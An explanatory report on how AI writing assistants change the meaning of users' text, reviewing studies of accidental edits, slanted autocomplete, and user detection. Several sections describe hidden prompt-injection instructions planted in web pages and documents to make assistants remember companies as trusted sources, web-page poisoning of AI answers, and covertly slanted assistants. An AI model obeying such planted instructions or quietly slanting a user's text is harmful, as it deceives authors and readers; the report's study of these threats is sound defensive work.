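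A more recent case is harder to interpret. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. Asked about the 2020 election on its first day, the chatbot said that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result. A day later it declined to discuss past elections. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) says it was unclear whether officials had changed the chatbot's settings. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* says in its headline that they had, but its evidence is that the chatbot's answers changed. Those answers also show that the chatbot stopped giving an official estimate of how many people would lose health insurance under a new law.

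A limit on political questions would be an ordinary choice for a government service, and the chatbot openly refused to answer. The limit might still serve the administration's interests by keeping users from seeing inconvenient figures. As with Grok, the change affected the chatbot's answers, not users' own text.

### Hidden instructions in pages and documents

Companies are already trying to influence assistants they don't control. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different hidden instructions from 31 companies. Many were behind website buttons offering an AI summary. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both the request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

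Many assistants keep such notes and use them in later conversations, so one click could affect advice weeks afterwards. An author who once had an assistant summarise a health company's blog might later find the assistant recommending that company as a reference. The companies were all real businesses, and some worked in health, finance or law. Microsoft documented the attempts but didn't measure how often they changed the advice users received. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some of the behaviour no longer occurs in its own products. Most assistants let users view and delete saved notes.

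In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known patterns of hidden instructions and added results from two specialised search services. After checking the matches, they confirmed about 15,400 instructions. About 1,500 of these were meant to improve someone's reputation, for example by promoting a product, demanding a citation or asking for a positive review. Most of the instructions had other purposes, and many were meant to disrupt automated visitors, protect content from reuse or expose bots.

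In the main web collection, roughly 8 pages in every million contained a confirmed instruction. That is probably an undercount, because the search could find only familiar kinds of wording. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display, so people reading the page wouldn't see them.

Estimates of how often such instructions work vary widely. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models given pages reduced to plain text followed the instructions most often, but still only 8% of the time. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%, probably because the structure helped the models distinguish hidden comments from the main text. Software that converts files to plain text before passing them to a model may therefore make the problem worse.

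Lian and colleagues had found much weaker defences in 2025. They placed one of four instructions in the middle of a Word document, uploaded the document to seven popular services and asked for a summary. Five services followed the instruction to describe the document dismissively. Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi followed all four instructions, while ChatGPT and Claude resisted them all.

The two results are difficult to compare. Lian and colleagues wrote instructions for documents that a user would upload, and tested services that have since changed. Kimi's response could also differ when they repeated the same test. Both studies measured summaries, so neither shows how often a hidden instruction would alter an author's sentences during an edit.

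Someone may be able to influence an assistant without a hidden instruction, just by publishing a web page. Dnes.bg's *Разкриха колко лесно се манипулира ИИ на Google, за да разпространява лъжи* describes a BBC investigation in which the reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website about his supposed talent for competitive hot-dog eating. By the next day, leading AI tools were repeating the claim. The BBC found people using the same method to play down health concerns about supplements and to influence answers about retirement savings. An author who asks an assistant to find supporting evidence could end up citing such a page. This method affects material the assistant adds, and the BBC's examples did not involve edits to a user's text.

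### Why the record is incomplete

In deployed products, companies have put unrequested text into users' work, and people inside a company have secretly slanted a chatbot's answers. Outside companies have tried to plant instructions that favour them. None of these cases shows a writing assistant deliberately changing the meaning of a sentence the user wrote. The closest evidence comes from the laboratory studies of biased autocomplete and of models with hidden slants.

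That gap could mean that such manipulation is rare. Companies have a lot to lose if customers discover it, and large schemes are hard to keep secret because employees can talk and people like Johnson extract standing instructions as a hobby. These safeguards are weaker for a small product that few people examine, or for a slant introduced in training, which no one could extract as text.

The incidents that became public were also unusually easy to notice. The Raycast line appeared thousands of times, in the same words, on a site that anyone could search. Grok raised South African politics in a conversation about a dog. On America.gov, people had screenshots of the earlier answers. An assistant that removed "may" from claims about a sponsor's product would leave none of these clues. The wording would differ in every document, most of the documents would be private, and many authors would no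 longer have the draft.

Suppose an assistant strengthened such claims in 10,000 documents, and one author in a thousand noticed and complained publicly. That would produce ten complaints about ten different sentences, and each change would look like an honest mistake.

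## How often do assistants change meaning without anyone intending it?

Assistants accidentally drop hedges, add claims and shift emphasis often enough that a deliberate change may not stand out. One missing "may" is therefore not strong evidence that someone has tampered with the assistant. A checker has to pick out the deliberate change from many accidental ones, and a manipulator who is caught can usually make a plausible case that the model was at fault. How much this helps manipulators depends on how common accidental changes are and which requests lead to them.

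### An essay trial

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked.

Twelve people refused to let the model write any of their essay, and another 16 used it lightly, mostly for information or advice. The other 27 relied on it heavily. The researchers set the threshold for heavy use at 40% of the text, using people's own estimates and checking them against the recorded chats.

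The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who had no model. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would become about 51%. The light users' essays were much like those written without a model.

The trial doesn't prove that the model made people neutral. The researchers randomly assigned who could use it, but participants chose how much to use it, and those with weaker opinions may have been more willing to let it write. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which essays were neutral. Without earlier drafts, nobody can tell what each person would have argued alone. Heavy users reported that their essays sounded less like them, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else, so few would have had a reason to look for a problem.

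### Revisions of 86 student essays

The second study is closer to ordinary editing. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all small models that are cheaper and less capable than their makers' best. The researchers asked the models to revise an essay generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, or expand its ideas.

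The researchers then converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and plotted the embeddings on a map where similar texts sit close together. The students' revisions moved short distances in various directions, while the models' revisions generally moved further and in a shared direction, into an area that no student essay had occupied. In the examples they examined, the edits tended to favour self-driving cars.

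Some of that movement probably came from changes in style. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and used 37–54% more positive words, while the students typically changed such features by less than 5%. An embedding depends on tone and vocabulary as well as claims, and it may barely change when a "not" is removed.

The large shifts under the paper's "minimal" request provide little evidence about light editing. According to the appendix, that request contained the instruction "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so a model that rewrote the whole essay was following instructions.

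The grammar request really was narrow and had a much smaller effect. With only the draft to work from, the three models moved the essays by 0.010 to 0.013 on the map. When the researchers added the expert's comments, the shift roughly tripled for the two models with reported figures, to 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini. Many of those comments concerned claims and evidence, so the models were asked to correct the grammar but also received advice on improving the argument. An author who pastes in a colleague's comments and asks for proofreading creates the same conflict.

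A plain grammar check, then, changed little on average, but a small average change doesn't rule out rare serious errors, such as the reversed comparison in the student's essay on self-driving cars.

### AI-written peer reviews

The third study looked at reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detection program classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one of each kind.

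The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, 0.3 points higher than the human average of 4.13, although the paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point. AI-generated reviews also commented on reproducibility more than twice as often as human ones, while human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity.

These differences could affect which papers a conference accepts. But they are weak evidence that assistants change meaning, because nobody knows what the reviewers who used AI thought of the papers or what they asked the model to do.

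Abdulhai and colleagues suggest on their project page that their findings may apply to many other forms of writing. That is plausible for full rewrites, but their results don't support it for simple grammar checks.

### Twenty edits in a row

People often send a document back to an assistant many times, and small errors can build up. Laban and colleagues measured this with DELEGATE-52, a set of editing tasks from 52 kinds of work, including accounting, recipes and computer code.

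Checking thousands of edited documents by hand would take too long, so the researchers used pairs of tasks that should cancel each other out. One pair works like this:

1. The model receives a non-profit's accounts and splits them into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one document in date order.
3. Ordinary software compares the rebuilt accounts with the original. A perfect model would have restored everything, so any difference in content is an error.
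4. The rebuilt accounts become the starting document for the next pair of tasks.

Each run had ten pairs, or 20 tasks. The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each kind of document. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. A model loses points for changing 200 g of butter to 800 g, but not for writing 200 g as 0.2 kg.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, damaged 3–6% of the content in the first pair of tasks and an average of about 25% by the end, when the average across all 19 models was 50%. Damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 tasks, GPT-5.4 had damaged about 9% of the content in documents of roughly 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 40% in documents ten times as long.

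The models restored some documents almost perfectly and then lost 10 points or more in a single round. These large failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. For the best three models, 6.5% to 14% of runs had such a failure in the first pair of tasks.

A few good results are poor evidence that an assistant is safe. If an assistant made a serious error in 5% of its edits, someone who checked ten edits would have a 60% chance of finding no serious errors.

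The type of damage also changed as models improved. The researchers counted items such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after each run. They classed missing items as deletion and the remaining damage as corruption, where items were still present but wrong. Deletion accounted for 70–73% of the damage by two of the weakest models, but only 22–27% for two of Anthropic's stronger ones. An author may notice that a document has become shorter, but an altered figure in a document of the right length is much easier to miss. A stronger model can therefore make fewer errors that are harder to find.

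### Why the 25% figure doesn't apply to polishing

The round-trip method works only if a task has an exact opposite. Laban and colleagues explain that a request to "improve the writing style" has many acceptable results, so no instruction could reliably restore the original text. They therefore left out this kind of request, though it is the one users of writing assistants are most likely to make.

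Polishing is in some ways easier than these tasks, because a model can polish a paragraph without moving any information, while splitting accounts into files and merging them again means moving almost every entry. The researchers also gave the models irrelevant files along with the document, and nobody checked the work between tasks. This suggests that 25% is too high an estimate for ordinary editing.

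In other ways, polishing is riskier. Asking a model to improve style gives it room to change the wording, which can turn "may have fallen" into "has fallen". A program that checks ingredients and quantities would not check for that. GPT-5.2 also did somewhat worse on natural prose than on repetitive, structured text when the researchers compared documents in single round trips.

After the paper drew wide attention, Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, described the benchmark as a stress test. It says that finished products can reduce the damage by checking the model's work and using specialised tools, and notes that the average damage to Python code was below 1%.

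The programmer Simon Willison raised a more specific objection in a Hacker News discussion of the paper by Laban and colleagues. He argued that frequent users already know not to pass long documents through a model repeatedly, and that using tools to read and write whole files is equivalent to doing so. This is a fair criticism of the setup, although GPT-5.4 made 45% of its edits using only code.

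Newer models should do better, since scores on the benchmark rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. But in July 2026, *DocOps* (2026) reported that document-editing systems still did substantially worse on longer tasks and on tasks that required them to preserve a document's structure.

### Newer models and prose

More recent studies of research papers are more useful for text checkers. When Liao and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-6-astra and Claude Opus 5.5, only to polish paragraphs, the models weakened 3–11% of the authors' claims or limited them to the tested settings, and retracted almost none.

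The request made a large difference to how often assistants changed claims. When Liao and colleagues asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted 0.4%. GPT-6-astra retracted claims about as often when asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of review. An author might make that request as a precaution, without expecting the conclusions to change.

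In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, researchers asked GPT-6-Luna to make paragraphs more convincing while preserving the facts and the strength of every claim. Still, 29.5% of the edits failed automated checks for changes to content. The true rate could be lower, because some rejected edits may have been sound and the paper does not report how many were. It could also be higher, because a person who reviewed 30 items that the main checker had accepted but a second had rejected found 13 to be faulty.

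The researchers had first tried rewriting whole papers, and none of the 28 rewrites passed. That isn't surprising, because if each paragraph had an independent 70.5% chance of passing, only about 3% of ten-paragraph documents would have no failures.

Other research also suggests that assistants change meaning unintentionally, but it is less useful for estimating how often. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a preliminary test in which models were asked to make cautious, accurate paragraphs "more polished and compelling". Even with added safeguards, 60–63% of the revisions contained unsupported numbers, more promotional wording or fewer hedges. That figure is hard to treat as a rate of changed meaning because the paragraphs were artificial and losing a hedge doesn't always change the meaning.

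Models also add ideas when they rewrite text. In *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026), researchers used models to clarify what citizens had written in public consultations. Some versions included an analysis or conclusion that the citizen had never expressed, and human annotators spent much of their effort removing additions. The researchers examined only outputs that annotators had corrected, so their sample can't be used to estimate how common such additions are.

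### What error rate should a checker assume?

No single rate fits every request. The studies also count different things, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Request | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the grammar | Very small average shift, but at least one reversed claim | Abdulhai and colleagues |
| Polish a paragraph | 3–11% of claims softened, almost none retracted | Liao and colleagues |
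| Make a paragraph more convincing but keep its meaning | 29.5% of edits failed automated checks | *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* |
| Make a paragraph hold up under peer review | 8–38% of claims softened, up to 7.9% retracted | Liao and colleagues |
| Rewrite a whole paper | None of 28 passed automated checks | *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* |
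| Restructure a document and restore it | 3–6% of content damaged by the best three models | Laban and colleagues |

When an assistant is asked to polish text, it is reasonable to start by assuming that it will change the strength of about one claim in 20. The paragraphs that Liao and colleagues used had about six claims each, so that rate would mean roughly one change every three paragraphs. When an assistant is asked to make text more convincing, a checker should expect a problem in up to one paragraph in three. If the assistant has rewritten a whole document, it is safest to assume that at least one claim has changed.

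These figures are rough. Most of the evidence comes from research papers and student essays in English, and AI models did much of the counting. Some of the changes are improvements, as many of GPT-6-astra's retractions were. An editor can get better estimates by checking a sample of their own assistant's work.

If 30% of paragraphs contained a meaning change, about 79% of the flags from the checker in the opening section's example would be correct, compared with 8% when 1% of items are faulty. But most of the changes it found would be accidental. If 300 of 1,000 paragraphs contained an accidental change and another 10 a deliberate one, even a perfect checker would flag 310 paragraphs, only 10 of them with deliberate changes.

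### Why accident is hard to rule out

A change is evidence of manipulation only to the extent that a manipulated assistant would make it more often than an honest one. Suppose a manipulated assistant removes "may" from nine in ten claims about a sponsor's product, and an honest one removes it from one in ten. If one assistant in 1,000 is manipulated, one such removal raises the probability that the assistant is manipulated from 0.1% to about 0.9%. If honest assistants removed the word from only one in 1,000 claims, the same edit would raise the probability to about 47%.

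Assistants that haven't been manipulated often soften or strengthen claims, but they are unlikely to add a link to a particular product while correcting a typo, so an added link is more suspicious. Even so, an unusual change doesn't prove that someone intended it to appear there. GitHub deliberately wrote its tip about Raycast, but said a programming error put it in other people's pull requests.

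Repeating the request may not show whether a change was deliberate either. A model can give different answers to the same request, so a deliberate change might not reappear. If it does, the cause could be a secret instruction or a habit from training, such as GPT-6-astra's tendency to retract claims.

An author who complains about one altered sentence will probably hear that models make mistakes. Published error rates support that explanation, and in most cases it will be true.

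## Do authors notice misleading suggestions, and what helps them?

In experiments, people without extra help accepted most of the false or flawed suggestions researchers gave them, and most people who wrote with a slanted assistant called it balanced. People did better when they had tools for checking a suggestion or had to give a reason for accepting it. General warnings about bias made no difference to people using slanted autocomplete.

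### Planted errors in travel emails

Three years before leading the study of 20 edits in a row, Philippe Laban worked on a possible remedy, a text editor called InkSync (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023, *Beyond the Chat*). It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, a leading model then but now long out of date. Chatbots usually return a whole new draft, so the author has to find the changes. In a survey of 64 American office workers, 17% said they copied such drafts in full.

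InkSync shows each change as a separate suggestion inside the document, with added and deleted words in different colours. The author accepts or dismisses each one. Three further steps deal with false information:

1. *Warn:* a label tells the author when a suggestion contains new, unverified information.
2. *Verify:* the author can ask for relevant web searches, read the results and mark the suggestion as verified, incorrect or not sure.
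3. *Audit:* later, the author or someone else opens a view that highlights all the remaining text that came from the assistant, and checks it again.

The warning marks suggestions that add information, whether or not that information is true. Laban and colleagues reasoned that a model may be able to detect that a fact is new even when it can't detect that the fact is wrong. To test this, they took 200 suggestions, half of which GPT-4 had flagged as adding information, hid the flags and classified the suggestions by hand. Their classifications matched GPT-4's on 97.5% of the suggestions. The five disagreements were borderline cases, such as a suggestion that promised the customer a "gastronomic adventure".

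The researchers then asked 35 people to edit emails for an invented travel agency. Participants had five minutes per task to tailor a template to a customer's interests and destination. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected Americans to know little about. The researchers also made the assistant introduce subtle factual errors in some of its replies, so that about half of its suggestions were false.

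Participants kept out 23.4% of the false suggestions without warnings or search help, and 43.5% with both. In a final task, participants audited emails from the earlier tasks. Editing with warnings and searches, followed by an audit, prevented or detected 73% of the errors.

These are real improvements, but the help with editing was less effective than the paper's introduction suggests. The share of errors that participants accepted fell from 76.6% to 56.5%, a reduction of about a quarter. The introduction gives the reduction as 44%, but 43.5% is the share of errors that participants kept out.

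Participants had little time to check suggestions. In the five-minute task with search help, the assistant made about six suggestions, and each check took 44 seconds on average. Checking them all would have taken about four and a half minutes. Participants checked two on average, so some errors probably got through because participants didn't check them, rather than because they checked and were fooled.

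### What the InkSync warning would miss

Participants apparently did the unaided task first and the task with warnings second. By then they had practised with the assistant and may have seen some of its mistakes, so they might have rejected more errors even without the new tools. They were wary by the end, rating the accuracy of the system's information only 3.2 out of 5 on average in the final survey. The paper doesn't report having half the participants do the tasks in the opposite order, which could have separated the effect of the tools from the effect of practice.

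For detecting manipulation, a more serious weakness is that the same model writes the suggestions and flags them. The researchers describe telling GPT-4 to add false facts, but they don't mention telling it to hide those facts from the warning system. The 97.5% agreement therefore shows how well the flag works when nobody is trying to defeat it. A manipulated assistant could leave its own additions unflagged, and an author who had learned to rely on the warnings might then check those additions less carefully than before. A warning about manipulation would have to come from software that the assistant doesn't control.

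The flag is also limited to information that a suggestion adds. GPT-4 was instructed not to flag spelling corrections or rephrasings of facts already in the document. If InkSync suggested deleting "although the count covers only three months" from the officer's report, the change would probably not trigger a warning, because it adds nothing. GPT-4 could also treat a change from "may have fallen" to "has fallen" as a rephrasing and not flag it.

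An author would still see the deleted words crossed out when deciding whether to accept the change. The audit gives less protection, because it highlights only text remaining in the document. An auditor might check every highlighted phrase and never learn that the report once mentioned a limitation.

InkSync's checks are therefore useful for catching the new claims and citations in the catalogue of misleading changes, but much less useful for catching deleted limitations, missing conditions and lost hedges. The experiment didn't test those omissions, since the planted errors were false travel recommendations that a web search could expose.

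### Giving a reason for each decision

Another way to slow authors down is to make them explain their choices. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tried this with students on a data science course at an American university. The students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight pieces of revision advice, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Students chose which advice to follow, and the model rewrote their drafts to match.

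The researchers randomly assigned students to different ways of responding to suggestions. They mainly compared 65 students who only accepted or rejected each suggestion with 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who didn't. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81%, a difference that could easily be chance. Having to give a reason therefore made students more selective without making them reject more good advice. Each student received equal numbers of sound and flawed suggestions, so about 32% of the suggestions accepted into the revisions were flawed when students gave reasons, compared with about 45% when they didn't.

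The four flawed suggestions each had a different kind of fault:

| Flaw | What the assistant suggested | Reasons students gave for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Adding an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references | 24 said it contradicted or had no bearing on their argument; 14 noticed a factual error |
| Decontextualisation | Using a data source irrelevant to the project | Many recognised that it didn't fit the project, or called it unnecessary |
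| Invalid inference | Interpreting possible results in an illogical way | 22 spotted the faulty logic; 8 called the addition unnecessary |
| Genre mismatch | Putting the hypothesis after a long background section | 12 called the change unnecessary; others said it didn't suit a proposal or the assignment |

Acceptance fell for all four flaws, and none of these drops was likely to be due to chance. The statistical evidence was strongest for fabrication and weakest for invalid inference.

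The reasons students gave show that they often rejected a suggestion without seeing what was wrong with it. Of the 24 who said that the fabricated theory didn't suit their argument, 18 gave no other reason. One asked why they would offer evidence against their own side. That student was right to reject the theory, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a genuine theory that challenged their view and accept an invented one that supported it. Someone trying to slip a false citation into a text would therefore have a better chance if it supported the author's argument.

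Students who spotted the fabrication had looked for the source, noticed a conflict with what they knew about learning, or decided the claim needed more investigation. Tao and colleagues point out that asking authors to explain their decisions may therefore help most when they already know the subject. An author who asks for help in an unfamiliar field can explain their decision at length and still be wrong.

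Students often gave thin reasons for accepting flawed advice. They wrote "worth adding" or "extra evidence always nice", or repeated the assistant's claimed benefits, such as better flow. Ten of the 64 students accepted all eight suggestions, typically in about two minutes, or 15 seconds per suggestion, including writing the reason. An employer who required written reasons could also receive many thin ones.

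### Do separate decisions help?

Chatbots often list their suggestions and then offer to apply them all. To compare this with deciding on each suggestion separately, Tao and colleagues let a third group of students accept all, reject all or accept some of the suggestions. Students who chose "some" were supposed to pick the ones they wanted, but an error in the set-up stopped them from selecting more than one. The researchers could therefore use only the initial choice and couldn't tell which suggestions this group would have accepted.

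In this group, 32% of students accepted all eight suggestions, almost the same as the 31% among students who judged each suggestion separately without giving reasons. The figure was 16% among students who gave reasons, although the difference between 31% and 16% could be due to chance. Many students accepted every change even though a separate "accept" button let them consider each one.

It isn't clear why writing reasons helped. It takes time, and the extra time may explain part of the effect. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, but suspicion alone would probably have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions too.

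The class exercise was ungraded, so students had little incentive to write careful reasons. The researchers also didn't measure whether the revised proposals were better. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so the acceptance rates can't predict how much bad advice people take in everyday use, though the comparison between the groups is more reliable.

### Slanted autocomplete

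An author can reject a false citation by checking the source. Slanted autocomplete is harder to check, because it may contain no false statement.

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of this kind of influence. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to praise social media for some participants and criticise it for others.

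People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a later survey, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Across the full range of answers, each assistant moved opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered a small effect, but the task took only about six minutes.

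Laziness explains only part of the result. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. Those who rushed were the most affected, but people who spent four to six minutes writing also produced slanted posts.

Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% did when it argued for their own side, compared with 30% when it argued against them. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers asked participants about their original opinions only after the writing task, and the assistant had influenced some of their answers.

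### Two larger experiments

A later study dealt with that weakness. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, worked with Jakesch and others on *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It reports two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

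Dolan (2026) describes both experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, another had GPT-3.5 autocomplete that favoured testing, and the third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than the group that wrote alone.

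Autocomplete also had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. The researchers think part of the shift happened because the assistant led people to write slanted views themselves. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it. Writing one side of an argument may also make that side easier to remember. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

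Even the people who never accepted a suggestion, about 30% of the autocomplete group, shifted towards the assistant's view. They chose to ignore the suggestions and may have differed from other participants in other ways, which makes this finding harder to interpret. However, in the social media experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none would have started further from the assistant's view, which makes their shift more striking. A log of accepted suggestions would show no influence on these writers.

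In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them autocomplete that leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. People with the slanted autocomplete shifted their opinions in the direction of the slant, while people who wrote alone did not.

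The slanted suggestions could look legitimate. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", which the assistant completed with an argument based on the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Fact-checking that argument would find nothing false. About three-quarters of the people who received slanted suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them.

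An assistant can also affect decisions about other people. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 people to assess two applicants, Jennifer and John, for a job as a financial analyst. Autocomplete suggested short phrases for the written assessments. For some participants, the phrases about Jennifer stressed stereotypically masculine traits, such as being analytical or ambitious. These participants judged her more competent, favoured her as a leader and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her.

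Liu and colleagues were trying to reduce bias against women, and many employers would welcome part of that result. But the writers' decisions changed because someone else had chosen which adjectives to offer them. In a real company, a manager might see a fair and well-written assessment and have no reason to ask where the adjectives came from.

### When do warnings work?

In the second autocomplete experiment, warning participants that the assistant was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whether the warning came before they wrote or immediately afterwards. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that "nothing helped".

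Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) describes three experiments in which people classified items with the help of a biased AI system. In two of them, people who were warned made fewer mistakes and followed fewer of the biased recommendations. One of these warnings included the system's error rate, and the other was only that the system could be wrong. In the third experiment, a general warning didn't stop people from following wrong suggestions while the system was helping them, but it made them less likely to repeat the system's bias later, when they worked alone.

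A warning about political bias can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people with a misconception about economics had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold. People were harder to persuade when they thought the chatbot was politically biased, so their distrust would have made them less likely to correct the misconception.

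These results differ from the autocomplete findings but don't contradict them. In a classification task, each recommendation is right or wrong, and a person can compare it with the item in front of them. In a conversation, it is obvious which words come from the chatbot. Autocomplete inserts an argument into the writer's own sentence, where a general warning doesn't help the writer decide which words to distrust.

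All the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who didn't have to give reasons still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. InkSync's warning was more useful, probably because it appeared beside a particular suggestion and came with a way to check it by searching. The InkSync experiment can't show how much the warning helped by itself, because participants received the warnings and the searches together.

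Williams-Ceci told Dolan that warnings may need to appear alongside the slanted suggestions while people write. That would be worth testing, but it requires a way to recognise slanted suggestions. Until someone finds one, a company that puts "AI can make mistakes" under a text box is doing very little to protect its users.

### Why a position written beforehand helps

Authors commonly check a suggestion by reading it and asking whether they agree. Their agreement is weak evidence that the suggestion says what they meant, and may just mean that they have grown used to it. In the autocomplete experiments, people rarely noticed a slant that matched their own opinion, and when the assistant had shifted their opinion, they judged its suggestions by the new one.

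A position that the author writes down before using the assistant is a better reference, because the assistant can't have influenced it. It can be very short. Before asking for help with the report, the council officer might write:

> People who use the lane report better health. We can't tell from the survey whether the lane is the reason, so I'd say only that there is a link.

This note records the officer's main conclusion, how certain they are of it, and the most important limitation. If the finished report includes the claim that the lane improved health, the officer can use the note to spot the conflict instead of relying on memory. The note also helps with autocomplete, where there may be no earlier draft to compare with the text.

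Naaman has a similar habit. He told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea is his.

The evidence for this method is indirect. Participants in the second autocomplete experiment had given their opinions weeks earlier, and the assistant still influenced them, so recording an opinion doesn't make people immune. But the researchers could use the earlier answers to see that opinions had shifted, even though most participants didn't think they had been influenced. None of the autocomplete experiments tested whether authors would correct the shift if they reread their original position.

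The finished text may differ from the note for a good reason, such as better evidence or a good objection that the author found while writing. In that case, the author should be able to say what changed their mind. If they can't, they should return to their original position and recheck the suggestions that led them away from it.

The note would help the author notice a changed conclusion, but probably not a wrong unit or a misattributed quotation. To find those errors, the author needs to compare the two versions line by line. The note also doesn't help if the author's first opinion came from a conversation with the same assistant.

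### Are experts better at noticing?

Most participants in these experiments were students, office workers or members of the public. Experts should be better at spotting false statements in their own field, and some evidence from tasks other than writing supports this.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate educational videos. The raters first scored every video alone. They then saw an AI system's scores and explanations, said how far they agreed with each one and could change their own scores. The researchers had altered some of the AI scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of the errors were deliberate.

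The raters' agreement scores separated altered scores from correct ones moderately well. In a random pair of one altered and one correct score, the raters would have agreed less with the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They had already judged the work independently, much like an author who writes down a position beforehand. That may have helped them, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI scores first. The planted errors were also large, and the raters could check each one by watching the video.

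Doctors do a similar task when they check notes that software has drafted from speech, as they often do. *For the record* (2026), a review of such systems, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors who were at the consultation can check the note against their own memory, which is a good independent record. Even so, the paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the doctor has to recognise that something is missing. An author faces the same difficulty when an assistant deletes a limitation.

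Expertise may help less with slant. In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that noticing a wrong suggestion and noticing a change in one's own thinking are different skills. For example, a scientist may correctly reject an assistant's fix for one part of a grant proposal but still spend the afternoon on that part because the assistant criticised it.

Requarth supports this with research on other kinds of judgement. In one experiment, estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did students. The students admitted this, but the agents mostly said they had relied on their professional judgement. This is suggestive, but valuing a house is different from editing a paper, and experts may well resist influence better in their own writing. Requarth acknowledges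 that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own fields to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing.

### Changes that nobody has tested

None of the main experiments measured whether authors notice when a "may" or a limitation is removed from a sentence they have already written, which is the kind of change that should worry a careful author most. InkSync's planted errors were new facts, Tao and colleagues' flawed suggestions were advice, and the autocomplete experiments used slanted additions. The catalogue's quieter changes may be harder to catch than anything in these studies, or authors may be good at spotting changes to their own sentences because they remember writing them.

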